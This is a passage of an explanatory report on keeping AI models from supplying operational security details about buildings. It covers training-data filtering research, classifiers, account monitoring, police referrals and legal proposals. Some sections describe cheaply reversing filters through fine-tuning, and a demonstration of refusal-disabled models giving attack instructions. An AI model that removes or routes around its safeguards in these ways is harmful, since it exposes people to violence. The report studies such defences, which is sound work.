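The developer then trains a new model on the remaining text, and ideally another on the unfiltered text for comparison, and gives both the same tests. Scores on chess questions show whether the filter worked, and scores on questions about draughts, card games and everything else show what else the model lost. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

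### Results in biology and weapons science

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest public tests of filtering. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They targeted knowledge of biology that is related to weapons but harmless enough to study openly, and measured it with questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

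A language model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the target topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 percent of the main training data, were kept without further checks. A classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents could then check the rest and restore the harmless ones. Running it took less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train a model on the data. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two terms, 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training data.

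Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate what a model knows. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions, where random guessing scores 25 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version of the test that hides the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no clear loss in other subjects.

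The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of text. This resistance lasted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of the missing science, more than ten times as long as in models protected only after training. Adding false biology to the training data failed. It often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even wrong text about biology helped them guess.

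*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a smaller effect from removing information about CBRN weapons from the training data. Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, erasing a third of the model's lead over random guessing. Performance on tests of harmless abilities did not drop significantly. But the unfiltered model did little better than guessing, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much filtering would lower the accuracy of a model that would otherwise score well.

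Chen and colleagues' difficulty with labels is more relevant to filtering out details about guards and floor plans. They had no labelled documents, so they asked a language model to write harmful and harmless examples, and compared six classification methods, most of them on these examples. A large model following written instructions scored best, but running it on all the training data would have taken too much compute, so they combined it with a smaller classifier. The combination did not reduce the trained model's harmful knowledge, and its score on the harmful questions rose slightly. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the invented ones. Anyone who filters for operational details would probably have to start with invented examples too.

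Results elsewhere are mixed. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering out whole fields of science or engineering can give lasting protection, while filtering out toxic language or narrower scientific topics does not. They also cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download.

O'Brien and colleagues explain this by suggesting that toxicity is a tendency a model can pick up from almost any text, whereas precise knowledge comes from a few documents, so removing those documents should work. By that reasoning, a museum's guard rota would be an ideal target because hardly any documents contain it, but those documents are difficult to find.

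### Filtering words and isolating knowledge

A sensitive sentence may also appear in a long, harmless document. Rathi and Radford (2026) mention in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. They therefore filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and wanted the model to keep its knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

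After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. After document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Token filtering also did less damage to the model's ability in biology for the same loss of ability in medicine. Even a small increase in the number of wrong labels made the method much less effective. A poor classifier could still work if the researchers set it to remove far more text and trained a larger model, but the models then also lost some ability in other subjects.

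Missed documents are a serious weakness of any filter, because the model learns from them as usual. An alternative is to let the model learn the subject but confine that knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested a version in which text labelled as being on the target subject changes only a small reserved set of weights, which the developer sets to zero after training. Missed documents do less harm than with a filter, because they mostly change the same reserved weights, which the model already uses for that subject.

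One of their tests used a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, and aimed to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 1 million tokens. In a larger test on Wikipedia, the method removed biology more thoroughly than filtering did, but needed about 5 percent more computing to reach the same general ability.

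In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 5 billion parameters with separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. When every document was labeled correctly, removing modules worked about as well as filtering the data. When half of the data had no labels, the filtered model was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model that had completed 85 percent of its training. The model with its modules removed was only as good as an ordinary model that had completed 60 percent.

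Both methods have to be in place from the start of training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finished models. It adds new components, uses further training to move hazardous knowledge into them, and then deletes them. In one version of Qwen3.5, an open Chinese model, this lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions by 48 percentage points and changed general knowledge by less than 3. After 250 million tokens of ordinary further training, accuracy rose only from 32.4 to 42.8 percent. With a standard form of unlearning, which alters a model's existing weights to suppress a subject, it went from 44.1 back up to 78.3 percent.

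### What carries over to guards and floor plans

These experiments mostly removed whole subjects, such as biology, Spanish or nuclear physics. Subjects like these have their own vocabulary, thousands of similar documents, and tests with known answers. General security knowledge, such as how alarms work, shares these features to some extent, so a developer could probably filter out much of it. But installers, locksmiths and museum staff would lose a useful assistant, and the poor results for narrow topics suggest the protection might not last.

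Details about particular places are harder to filter. They are scattered through maps, planning records, local news, job advertisements and manuals, and have no distinctive vocabulary. A list of terms worked for O'Brien and colleagues because few documents outside biology contain two or more terms like "pathogen". A page that reveals when staff unlock a side door may contain only words like "door", "deliveries" and "Tuesday", which also appear on millions of harmless pages.

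Many layouts are also images, but the filters in these experiments process text. Local records are in local languages. Casper and colleagues list other languages and other types of data among the unsolved problems of filtering.

Labelling would be difficult too. A biologist can usually classify a paper by reading it, but a reviewer can't tell from a page about a loading bay whether its details are correct and current, or whether a sign outside already displays them.

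Confining the knowledge to part of the model would probably work less well than it does for biology. Documents that the labelling missed change the reserved weights only if they resemble the labelled ones, and one building's delivery times have little in common with another's alarm layout. Roland and colleagues mention related work that isolates a large number of individual facts, though at only one model size, and a developer would still have to know which facts to isolate.

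Some details are harmless individually but sensitive in combination. *Decouple to Forget* (2026), which describes a method for editing sensitive content out of a model's answers, defines the smallest set of facts that together reveal something sensitive. To find that set, the method needs a checker that can detect whether an answer reveals the secret. A filter that reads training documents one at a time has no answer to check. It would pass the catering order, the coach booking and the road-closure notice that together revealed a military exercise. If it removed one of them, a hotel reservation might supply the missing information. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models can infer information from pieces scattered across their training data. They consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities can arise from documents that a filter has approved.

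A precise list of what to remove would help with several of these problems, but it would itself be sensitive because it would describe the weak points of every site on it. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the text their filter removed, although it was only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous biology. A collection of real alarm layouts would need much stronger protection. But the developer would have to show parts of it to the people who label examples and check the filter, and site owners might reasonably refuse to contribute.

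### One document in a million

The rarity of sensitive documents makes filtering harder still. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has 10 billion documents, of which 10,000 contain sensitive operational details. A classifier that catches 99 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless documents would remove 9,900 sensitive documents and about 100 million harmless ones, leaving 100 sensitive documents in the data. This classifier is probably better than anyone could build for this purpose.

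The same classifier would do much better on a broad subject that makes up one document in a hundred:

| | Broad subject (1 document in 100) | Scattered details (1 in a million) |
|---|---|---|
| Target documents | 100 million | 10,000 |
| Target documents removed | 99 million | 9,900 |
| Harmless documents removed | 99 million | About 100 million |
| Target documents missed | 1 million | 100 |
| Precision | 50% | 0.01% |

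The figures for the broad subject are realistic. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* had 44 percent precision at 98 percent recall. When filtering for the scattered details, only about one in 10,000 removed documents is sensitive.

O'Brien and colleagues removed more than 8 percent of their data without clear harm to the model, so losing 1 percent wouldn't necessarily make a model noticeably worse overall. But a classifier trained to look for entrances, guards and alarms would most often wrongly flag accessibility guides, fire-safety advice and news about building work. The model could lose much of what it knows about those subjects while its average score barely changed.

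People could check the flagged documents, but at a minute each, 100 million would take one person about 800 years of full-time work. A second classifier with the same error rates could check them instead. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, the two together would remove only about 1 million harmless documents but miss 199 sensitive ones. In practice, they would probably share many mistakes. To remove no more harmless documents than sensitive ones, the developer would need a classifier that wrongly flags only about one harmless document in a million.

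If a filter misses 100 of 10,000 biology papers, those 100 would cover only part of the subject, and the model would probably learn little from them. But a missed page about a building may contain everything sensitive that anyone has published about it. If each of 10,000 pages concerns a different building, a filter that misses 100 pages fully protects 9,900 buildings and leaves the other 100 unprotected.

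However, models recall such rare facts poorly, so the model might not have learned most of the 10,000 details even without a filter. The 100 missed documents are therefore less worrying, but removing the other 9,900 also achieves less than it seems to.

### Why retrieval limits the benefit

Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using the same information when it appears in the model's input. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. They had a language model write questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in their input, even though they hadn't learned the biology in training.

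An agent with a search tool can do the same with any public page about a building, such as the town library's newsletter. So the details that are easiest to filter out, because they are on public web pages, are also the easiest for an agent to look up. Filtering would make more difference for a model without a search tool, or for a page that is no longer online.

O'Brien and colleagues add that a model probably offers limited uplift when the information is easy to search for, because a person could use the search tool directly. The argument is convincing when one abstract contains the whole answer, but less so when the facts are scattered across sources.

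Circuit breaking complemented filtering in the same experiments. This further training disrupts a finished model's internal processing of a chosen subject, and it made the models much worse at using the abstracts. It failed when someone also fine-tuned the model. It would be hard to use for information about buildings, because a model that could not make sense of pages about entrances would be no help to a wheelchair user.

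The same weakness helps legitimate users. A museum's security staff, for example, can upload the museum's floor plan to a filtered model and ask for advice. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could also give only trusted users access to a database of the material it filtered out.

### Known and marked documents

Filtering is much more practical when someone already knows which documents to remove. The list of nuclear sites that the US Government Printing Office posted by mistake was a single identifiable document, and the soldiers' flashcards were sets of cards on particular websites. A developer could search the training data for copies without judging billions of other pages.

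Protective markings help in the same way. A search for the words "Safeguards Information" would find documents that carry the marking, along with regulations and news stories that merely mention it. Someone would have to check the matches, but there would be far fewer than 100 million. Developers can also leave out whole websites. Casper and colleagues report that blocking known risky sources, such as sites with a lot of adult or toxic content, is common, but there is no standard way of doing it. A developer could also block sites that host leaked documents.

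The simplest filter removes only exact copies of a document. A stronger one also catches excerpts by removing any passage that shares a short run of words with the document, but the shorter the run, the more harmless text it removes. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that a model can sometimes complete a passage word for word even after the stronger filter has removed it.

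That result may not apply to most leaks. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment with a model of about 1 billion parameters, removing from the training data every exact copy of 1,000 passages that the model could complete from memory. Many of the memorised passages were software licences and other standard text, and a model can presumably reconstruct a licence from the many similar ones that remain. A leaked guard rota has no near-copies unless a newspaper quoted it or somebody posted a summary, so removing it should work better.

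A developer can try to make a model forget particular items from a confidential document it has already learned. *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs* (2025) presents a system that takes a list of such items and makes the model repeat them less often. The researchers tested it on personal information in models they had fine-tuned on medical data, and on information they defined as confidential. It worked best on items that appeared most often in training, so it suits a widely copied leak better than a page that appeared once, although the model is also less likely to have memorised the single page.

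Removing a known document still requires its owner to either share it with the developer or search the training data without the developer's help. It also doesn't make the document secret again, because an agent may find copies on the web, so the site still has to change its procedures. But unlike a general filter for operational details, removing a known document takes out almost no useful text and lets the developer easily check that the copies are gone from the training data.

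### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have more reason to filter training data than companies that keep their models on their own servers. Users can remove separate safeguards from a downloaded copy, but they cannot undo filtering in the same way, because the model never learned from the filtered-out text.

Mistakes in filtering an open-weight model's training data are also permanent, because nobody can recall the copies. A company that discovers a leaked document in the training data of a model it runs itself can withdraw or replace the model. Casper and colleagues report that people were downloading the larger gpt-oss model, which is open-weight, more than 3 million times a month. Removing known and marked documents is therefore especially worthwhile before an open-weight release. Outsiders can't easily tell how many developers do this. O'Brien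 writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that developers of open models have published little about data filtering.

Users can also fine-tune an open-weight model to restore what a filter removed, and the computing costs little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) filtered viral proteins out of the training data for models that predict protein sequences instead of words. They restored the lost performance for about $80 or less, even in the largest model. They estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable training text. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting that text to be the main obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect.

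Developers can make it harder to restore filtered knowledge through fine-tuning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents, then used some of them at regular intervals during training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. To restore that ability in a model with about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. That was still only about 2 million tokens, or one ten-thousandth of the original training data. Token filtering, which looked powerful in Rathi and Radford's experiment, only about doubled the amount of text the attacker needed.

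Resistance to fine-tuning matters less for details about one building than it does for biology. A model fine-tuned on thousands of biology papers may help with questions that no single paper answers. But anyone who can fine-tune a model on a floor plan already has the plan and could give it to the model in a single message, and the fine-tuned model would offer little beyond what the plan shows.

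## Which other safeguards apply to it?

Filtering happens before anyone asks the model a question, so it can't distinguish a burglar from a fire officer. Later safeguards can respond to what someone asks, and sometimes to who is asking. The owner of the information can change or remove a page. The company that runs the chatbot can restrict its search tool, limit the model's answers, act against an account or report a user to the police.

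| Where someone can act | What they can see | What they miss | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source page | The page, and whether its details are correct | Who reads it, and copies elsewhere | Everyone who uses the page |
| Search tool | The query and the pages that match it | Harmless pages that matter only in combination | Readers, and sites that drop out of the results |
| Model's answer | The request and the conversation so far | A purpose the user never mentions | People whose harmless questions resemble dangerous ones |
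| Account | Many conversations over time | What the same person does elsewhere | Users who lose privacy, or their account by mistake |
| Police referral | The flagged conversation, and whatever the police can find out | People the provider never flagged | People wrongly reported, and the officers who check |

### The source page and the search tool

The owner of a building usually knows better than any AI company which details are sensitive and whether they are still correct. The owner can also change the arrangements a page describes. Once a museum has replaced its alarm, instructions for the old one hardly matter. But an owner can't choose who reads a public page, and removing it affects every reader. Under RAND's test for federal data, removal is worth considering only for details that are both useful to an attacker and hard to get elsewhere.

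Owners also have milder options. A theatre can announce that it has a step-free entrance but give directions only by telephone, much as the EPA keeps its accident analyses in reading rooms. It can also ask AI companies not to run their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, on its site. The companies can ignore the request, and it doesn't affect copies elsewhere. If they comply, a chatbot may be unable to tell a wheelchair user where the entrance is.

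Providers can leave pages out of search results. OpenAI says that ChatGPT search may not link to certain websites with illegal, harmful or sensitive content, such as exposed personal data or instructions for violence. Leaving out personal data could help protect people like the service members in GAO's 2025 audit. Filtering pages would do less to protect buildings, because a council newsletter and a page of opening hours contain nothing harmful, even if together they answer a sensitive question. Other search engines may still show a page that ChatGPT leaves out.

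### The nuclear classifier

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier that separates concerning conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. The company built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, and the Energy Department's national laboratories. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the work started from NNSA's list of nuclear risk indicators. The partners tested the classifier on more than 300 invented prompts to avoid using real conversations. NNSA then checked its classifications and helped refine it.

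Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96 percent accurate in preliminary testing on 300 prompts, which means it made about 12 mistakes. With so small a sample, its true accuracy on similar prompts could be anywhere from about 93 to 98 percent. The test was also too small to rule out a troublesome rate of false alarms. If half the prompts were harmless and the classifier flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2 percent, or 20,000 false alarms in every million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects.

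Real users also write differently from people who invent prompts, which may have spoiled one of Anthropic's attempts to filter training data. Anthropic has already used the classifier on conversations with Claude, and says early data suggest that it works well there. FedScoop cautions that the classifier could still flag people who mean no harm.

Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to the Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the Forum releases material from its own nuclear work only after expert review, because publishing it could create hazards. Outsiders may therefore never learn much about which conversations such classifiers misclassify.

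### Why the approach suits buildings less well

Nuclear weapon science has its own vocabulary, and a government agency knows which details matter. Few people outside weapons programmes need those details. Students, historians and reactor engineers ask about related subjects, but an expert can often tell from the content of a question alone whether answering it would reveal those details.

The content of a question about a building rarely shows whether it is concerning. A classifier that flagged every conversation about entrances, guards and cameras would mostly catch builders, tenants and disabled visitors. NNSA's experts could check the nuclear classifier's results by reading the prompts, but no expert could tell whether "which door do staff use after six?" is concerning without knowing why someone asked.

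A narrower classifier could flag requests to defeat a security measure, which have more distinctive wording. It would occasionally block a request from a homeowner who has forgotten the alarm code, and it would miss most questions about particular places, such as where a door is, because they don't involve defeating anything. For those questions, signs that the user means harm are more informative than the topic.

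### OpenAI's new limits on violence

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced limits on ChatGPT, some of which depend on the topic and some on the user. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks. ChatGPT will not reconstruct an attack or compare in detail how much harm different attacks caused. Users can still ask how attacks affected victims and communities, and how to spot warning signs.

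The limits on past attacks apply even when the details are available elsewhere online, and "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". After the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI defended ChatGPT's answers as facts anyone could find publicly. The company now accepts that public facts can sometimes be worth withholding, at least about past attacks. A rule that ignores the user's reason is simple to apply, and users gain nothing by lying about their reason. But an emergency planner studying a failed evacuation gets the same limited answer as everyone else.

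Another safeguard limits operational security knowledge directly. OpenAI will restrict the practical information ChatGPT gives teenagers about weapons and security systems, even when a question appears harmless, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). A fifteen-year-old who wants to understand the family's burglar alarm may therefore get less help than a parent would. Because OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals such as their behaviour, the teenage rules will also apply to some adults until they confirm their age through Persona, a verification company. OpenAI has not said how often this happens, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes.

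For adults, the most relevant change is that when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that could be misused. This suits questions about buildings better than a topic rule does, because ChatGPT can still fully answer a question about an entrance when the user's chats show no such signs. It depends on recognising the signs, but OpenAI has not defined them and says it is still working on how to recognise them reliably.

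ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when someone appears fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. The company said in October that the changes would begin within weeks, and it has published no results yet. It has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, with updates every six months.

A related safeguard failed a recent outside test. OpenAI had promised to notify parents about dangerous chats on linked teenage accounts. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts, and no alerts arrived. This is a good reason not to assume that an announced safeguard works, but it doesn't show that the new limits on violence will fail, because the test was about self-harm and came before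 those limits.

### Why intent shows across a whole conversation

A safeguard that checks each message separately could pass every message in a conversation that is alarming as a whole. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that an actor has ignored forty letters and will soon be forced to listen. An hour later, the user asks when the theatre's stage door opens, how long the actors usually stay after a show and where they park. A fan who wants an autograph might ask the same questions, and the user didn't request any information in the earlier message.

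GAO's tests suggest that a provider might learn more from a user's whole record than from single messages. One company's model refused about a hundred of the prompts. A provider that judges each message separately would count every refusal as a success, but a hundred refusals to one user on one subject are a reason to look at the account. Companies sometimes acted on what they saw, but late or clumsily. Raw Story reports that one platform erased parts of a conversation about weaknesses in the grid, possibly by mistake.

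Context can also make a request less suspicious. If the user had first explained that she arranges access for disabled theatregoers, and had asked about ramps and lift widths, her question about parking would be unremarkable. A provider that considers the whole conversation can therefore refuse fewer legitimate requests than one that judges each message alone, but it has to examine more of what people write.

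Some users, unlike the Moscow procurement manager, never reveal a purpose, so even the full record looks innocent.

### Account review and police referral

In April 2026, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* described the company's review process. Automated systems flag activity, and trained staff then read it in context because the systems may not fully capture "intent or nuance". Staff can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review or ban the user. After a ban, OpenAI may close the person's other accounts and try to stop new ones, which matters because the Tumbler Ridge attacker had opened a second account. Users can appeal.

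OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Rijo (2026) explains in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the user need not have named a target, a method and a time. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026 and says they are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo notes that the company did not disclose how many arrests or charges resulted, which countries were involved, how many referrals it had made in earlier quarters or how many conversations it had monitored. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether 200 referrals is too many or too few.

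One of the two news reports that OpenAI linked to as examples shows that a referral can have serious consequences for the person reported. A Brazilian farmer had allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. They held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. The referral may have saved the child's life if the allegation is true. The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lacked context that may change the meaning of his messages.

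False reports are hard to avoid because real plots are so rare. If 100 out of 100 million conversations revealed a real plan, a monitor that caught 90 of them and wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a thousand would also produce about 100,000 false alarms. Checking each for three minutes would take 125 people a full working week. If the reviewers correctly dismissed 99.9 percent of the false alarms, they would still refer about 100 innocent people, slightly more than the 90 real plotters the monitor caught. These figures are invented, but the workload is a real problem. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it was supposed to review.

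A mistake does more harm at each later step. A guarded answer wastes a few minutes of a harmless user's time, a wrongful ban can cut someone off from their work, and a wrongful referral to the police can put someone in jail. A provider can therefore reasonably give guarded answers on weak evidence, but it should have much stronger evidence before calling the police.

### Monitoring and privacy

One former reviewer told the Pulitzer Center that the work felt like reading people's diaries for a living. People confide in chatbots about illness, debts and marriages, and a monitor that looks for violent intent has to process those conversations too. Users who know this may stop asking for help, including some who might have been calmed by a sympathetic answer.

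Authorities can also request stored conversations, separately from OpenAI's own referrals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, of which 146 sought content. This was up from 309 requests in the previous six months, 209 of which led OpenAI to disclose data. These requests show that conversations a company keeps for safety reasons may later be used for other purposes. The requests are not limited to violence, so their growth doesn't show that more people are planning attacks.

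OpenAI has previewed a partial solution for business customers who don't want it to keep their data. Under what it calls Private Safety Processing, its systems analyse conversations for patterns of serious abuse, discard the text and keep only narrowly defined signals. OpenAI's staff never get access to the content. This protects privacy much better than human review, but it makes mistakes harder to catch, because nobody at OpenAI can read a flagged conversation and notice, for example, that a violent passage came from a novel.

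### Proposed legal duties

On December 3, 2026, 21 US prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other AI companies to ask for stronger safeguards against gun violence. Their group, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, wants chatbots to withhold information on subjects such as buying a gun without a background check, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). A way around a background check is a procurement workaround, so this part of the appeal concerns operational security knowledge. The group's other requests apply more widely:

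- When someone interested in firearms shows violent or suicidal intent, the chatbot should enter a "crisis protocol" that the user cannot undo by reframing the conversation or calling it role play.
- People should review high-risk conversations about firearms, and companies should refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams.
- Companies should publish their firearm policies in one place and audit them for as long as the service runs.

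The crisis protocol would make a chatbot remember an earlier threat, which is needed in the stage-door example. But if users can't undo the protocol, a novelist or someone who made a bad joke would also be stuck under it unless a human reviewer could lift it.

The prosecutors complain that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who indicate a plan to harm others. OpenAI has made 200 referrals, but under criteria that it wrote and can change. The prosecutors' letters ask the companies for meetings and do not create a duty to alert the police.

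Senator Hassan could push for further safeguards. Mascaro reports that Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027 and plans to devote one of its first hearings to AI risks. According to Raw Story, Hassan proposes to stop companies from releasing a model until its safeguards are adequate, make them report illegal activity to the police, and set up a continuing process for updating protections.

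The first proposal depends on what "adequate" means. All four platforms would have failed if the standard were that a persistent tester never gets a feasible plan. ChatGPT might have passed if the standard were the share of acceptable answers, since OpenAI found fault with only three of 325. Congress would have to choose between these standards, or find a better one, before a regulator could block anything.

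The second proposal has a precedent in US law, which already requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, about 300 times its rate of police referrals for violence. But these images are illegal in themselves, and software can recognise copies of known ones, whereas a question about a loading bay is legal and an angry remark often is too. A company that faced penalties for missing a plot, but none for reporting an innocent person, would probably report far more people than it does now. The proposed duty would be safer if it applied only to credible threats and required companies to send the whole conversation.

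### What open-weight models put out of reach

Most of these safeguards work only while a company runs the model. When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer, its developer can't see the conversation, close the account, call the police or fix a safeguard that turns out to be weak. Of Hassan's three proposals, only the power to block a release could do much about such a model, because it would apply before anyone has a copy.

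In April 2026, researchers from a counterterrorism centre of the Department of Homeland Security showed members of Congress models with their refusal mechanism disabled. An ordinary chatbot refused to plan an attack on a public event, while an altered model gave step-by-step instructions, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026). Representative Andy Ogles said that most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf and easy to access". This is good evidence that altered models will comply with harmful requests, but the account mentions no check on whether the instructions would have worked and no comparison with a search engine.

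Whichever model someone uses, a building's owner can still act, as can a seller who checks a buyer's licence and a guard who notices a stranger photographing the doors. The weights of a model on a laptop also don't contain this month's guard rota. The model has to search the web for current details, and the search company and website owners can still decide what to show. But a downloaded model can store textbook science permanently and repeat it without a connection. Open-weight release therefore weakens control over technical knowledge more than control over current details about a particular place.
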